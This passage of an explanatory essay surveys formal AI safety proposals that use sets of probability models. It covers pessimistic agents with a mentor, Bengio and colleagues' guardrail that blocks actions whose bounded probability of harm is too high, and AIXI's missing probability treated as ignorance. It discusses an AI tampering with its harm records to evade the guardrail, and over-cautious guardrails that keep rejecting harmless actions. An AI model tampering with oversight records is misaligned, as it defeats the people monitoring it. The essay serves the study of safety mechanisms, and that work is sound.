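This requires a great deal of pessimism. If *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, which would make the true model much more probable. This helps only to a limited extent, because the mentor's data can't change the ratio between the true model and the false one. If the false model starts a million times less probable than the true one, it stays that way until the event happens.

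The theorem also applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unforeseen disaster will be just as reluctant to cause an equally simple unforeseen success, so it has to leave such successes to its mentor.

The theorem also covers only the action that completes the event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, so an observer testing whether the choices are fair will eventually become 99% sure that they aren't. Cohen and Hutter show that this happens with certainty for every β. But the observer becoming 99% sure is itself an event that has never happened before. If the test is simple enough for the theorem to apply, a very pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, so the mentor must make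 it. The agent's earlier choices can still bring the observer so close to 99% that an ordinary choice by the mentor completes the event.

Redrawing the set at each step can reverse the agent's plans. In the urn game without the mentor, suppose the agent has two models, an urn with no black balls and an urn with 60, and gives each a probability of 1/2. If β is at least 1/2, it keeps both at first, so it plans "black" if yellow pays 1 and "red" if yellow pays 0. After it hears "not yellow", it gives the urn with 60 black balls a probability of 3/4.

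| β | Models kept after "not yellow" | Guess | Reverses its plan if yellow would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1/2 but below 3/4 | 60 black balls only | "Black" | 0 |
| At least 3/4 | Both | "Red" | 1 |

Every β in the table leads to a reversal in one version of the game, as every threshold did in Kovach's updating rule. The agent looks only at future rewards and keeps no record of what yellow would have paid.

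The safety theorem still holds, because its proof works one step at a time. Whatever the agent planned earlier, it won't take an action whose worst-case value is 0 if a better one exists. Such reversals should become rarer in familiar situations, since Cohen and Hutter prove that all the models in the set eventually make nearly the same predictions about the results of the agent's own policy. The models may still disagree about actions the agent never takes, and the theorem depends on that disagreement.

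The mentor also addresses the problem of traps, which the regret theorems for infra-Bayesian agents leave out. Cohen and Hutter cite a result that Kosoy proved in 2019, before infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent with an expert mentor and finitely many models can achieve low regret. But both Kosoy's result and Cohen and Hutter's assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption mild by including every world that a program could simulate, but then nobody could run the agent. Their set of models protects the agent against relying too heavily on its best model, whereas Kosoy's credal sets are for agents that have no fully correct model.

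### Bounding the probability of harm

A set of models can also be used to check another agent's decisions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that rejects any action an AI proposes if the probability of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom is right. Averaging the experts' estimates fails if the correct expert is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but someone on a large committee will always predict disaster, so the guardrail would reject every action unless it left out the least plausible experts.

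Their rule ranks theories by their current probability. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ this maximum never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

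Suppose three theories predict harm from an action as follows:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.90 |

If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps the third theory and its figure is 0.90. If α is 0.1, it drops the third theory and the figure falls to 0.05, which is lower than the ordinary Bayesian average of 0.094 because that average still counts the third theory. This guardrail can therefore be less cautious than a Bayesian one unless α is very small, as the theorem requires. For example, if the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005.

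Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a single reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Ten unknown yes-or-no features determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α near 1, it rejected little and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the Bayesian average, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

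With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, so it doesn't cover those middle values. The guardrail overestimated the probability of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When the true probability of harm was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let many agents die when its threshold was 0.1. If every action carries a 10% risk of death, the chance of surviving 25 actions is about 7%. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the risk of a whole sequence low unless the limit is tiny or the estimate of harm covers long-term consequences.

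The guardrail can interrupt an agent's plan partway through. Suppose tails counts as harm in the example of the coin with the ambiguous signal, and two theories are equally probable, one in which *E* is true and one in which it is false. Before the signal, both give tails a probability of 1/2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.6 approves a bet on heads. Whichever signal comes, the theories remain equally probable, but one of them now makes tails certain. The guardrail's figure rises to 1 and it rejects the bet, while the Bayesian average stays at 1/2. An agent could therefore complete the first half of a plan with the guardrail's approval and then find the second half blocked. That might be worse than never starting, for example if the second half was needed to make the first half safe.

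Bengio and colleagues use the same idea as Cohen and Hutter to deal with tampering. As long as the system's records are accurate, no data can separate the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "the system has recorded harm", so both will probably stay in the set if α is small enough. If the "harm has occurred" theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt at tampering, before anyone has seen an example.

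The later "Scientist AI" proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), makes a guardrail of this general kind central to its safety strategy. An AI estimates the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability crosses a threshold. The 2024 bound is one way to get a cautious estimate for this test. If a scenario has a probability of zero, probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so the guardrail rejects the query as unsafe. The result is much worse when an infra-Bayesian agent's update fails for a similar reason, because the agent becomes indifferent between its options.

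The 2024 theorem still requires the true theory to be among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like people's cautious accounts of what might go wrong. Kosoy's credal sets are partial explanations in this sense, though the guardrail would then have to search for the worst case within each hypothesis as well as across hypotheses. Over-caution is another open problem they list, because some simple theory may keep predicting harm from a harmless action however much data the system collects.

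Bengio and colleagues present their guardrail as part of a programme called "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024. The programme combines a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The world model may be a probability distribution over hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple for examples of situations where probabilities aren't enough. If the world model were a credal set instead, the verifier would have to check the specification against every distribution in the set. A proof of safety would then hold whichever of those distributions was correct. But verification would involve the same trade-off as robust planning, because a rectangular set is easy to check and a more accurate one may not be.

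### Missing probability as ignorance

In the proposals so far, the designer chooses how much the set contains, through error bars or a number such as α or β. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found a set already present in the theory of AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts its observations with a weighted mixture of programs, in which simpler programs have more weight. Some of these programs stop producing output partway. No algorithm can identify them all in advance, so the mixture has to include them, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1.

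Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that, and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. Suppose the agent's mixture gives the next bit a 0.5 probability of being 0 and a 0.3 probability of being 1, with 0.2 missing. The credal set contains every way of dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outcomes, so the probability of a 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent values a policy with the Choquet integral from Schmeidler's theory, which here equals the minimum expected utility over the credal set. A bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 1 is therefore worth 0.3, and the same bet on 0 is worth 0.5.

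If rewards are never negative and can be 0, this gives the same values as the usual definition for AIXI. The worst that can happen after a program stops making predictions is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. The two readings can give different values when 0 isn't a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop. The reward at step *t* has weight 1/2ᵗ.

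| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that treats silence as death avoids action 2. If it instead treats silence as ignorance, it prefers action 2, because the worst outcome it considers afterwards is a reward of 1 per step. Worst-case planning guards only against the outcomes an agent considers, and here those don't include death.

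The set changes as observations arrive. A program that has stopped producing output assigns no probability to the next observation, so it drops out of the mixture when that observation arrives. Other programs may stop later and leave new gaps.

Wyeth and Hutter also state that a policy that is best at the start remains best at every later time, except on histories to which the agent gives a probability of 0. This is because each gap belongs to a particular history, and the worst case fills it with the worst continuation of that history alone. The total value is therefore an ordinary expected utility in which a history that breaks off is valued as its worst continuation. A policy can't hedge one branch against another, so learning which branch is real doesn't destroy a hedge.

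Whether such an agent can represent Ellsberg's urn depends on the order in which it learns about the ball. If it first learns whether the ball is red, it can give red a probability of 1/3 and "not red" a probability of 2/3, and leave the split between black and yellow blank. That produces exactly Ellsberg's set. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can't keep red at 1/3 while leaving black and yellow open, whichever probabilities it leaves blank. Epstein and Schneider found the same dependence on order for rectangular sets.

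The partial hypotheses these gaps allow are also much weaker than Kosoy's. A program that stops can't start again, so it can't predict that every even bit of a sequence is 0 while making no prediction about the odd bits.

The contributions in infra-Bayesianism do the opposite, treating missing probability as the best possible result. A gap in a probability distribution doesn't determine which way to count it. Wyeth and Hutter accept this, and say that reading the gaps as ignorance doesn't alone justify pessimism. They suggest that one might instead look for a principled way to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which would return the agent to a single distribution.
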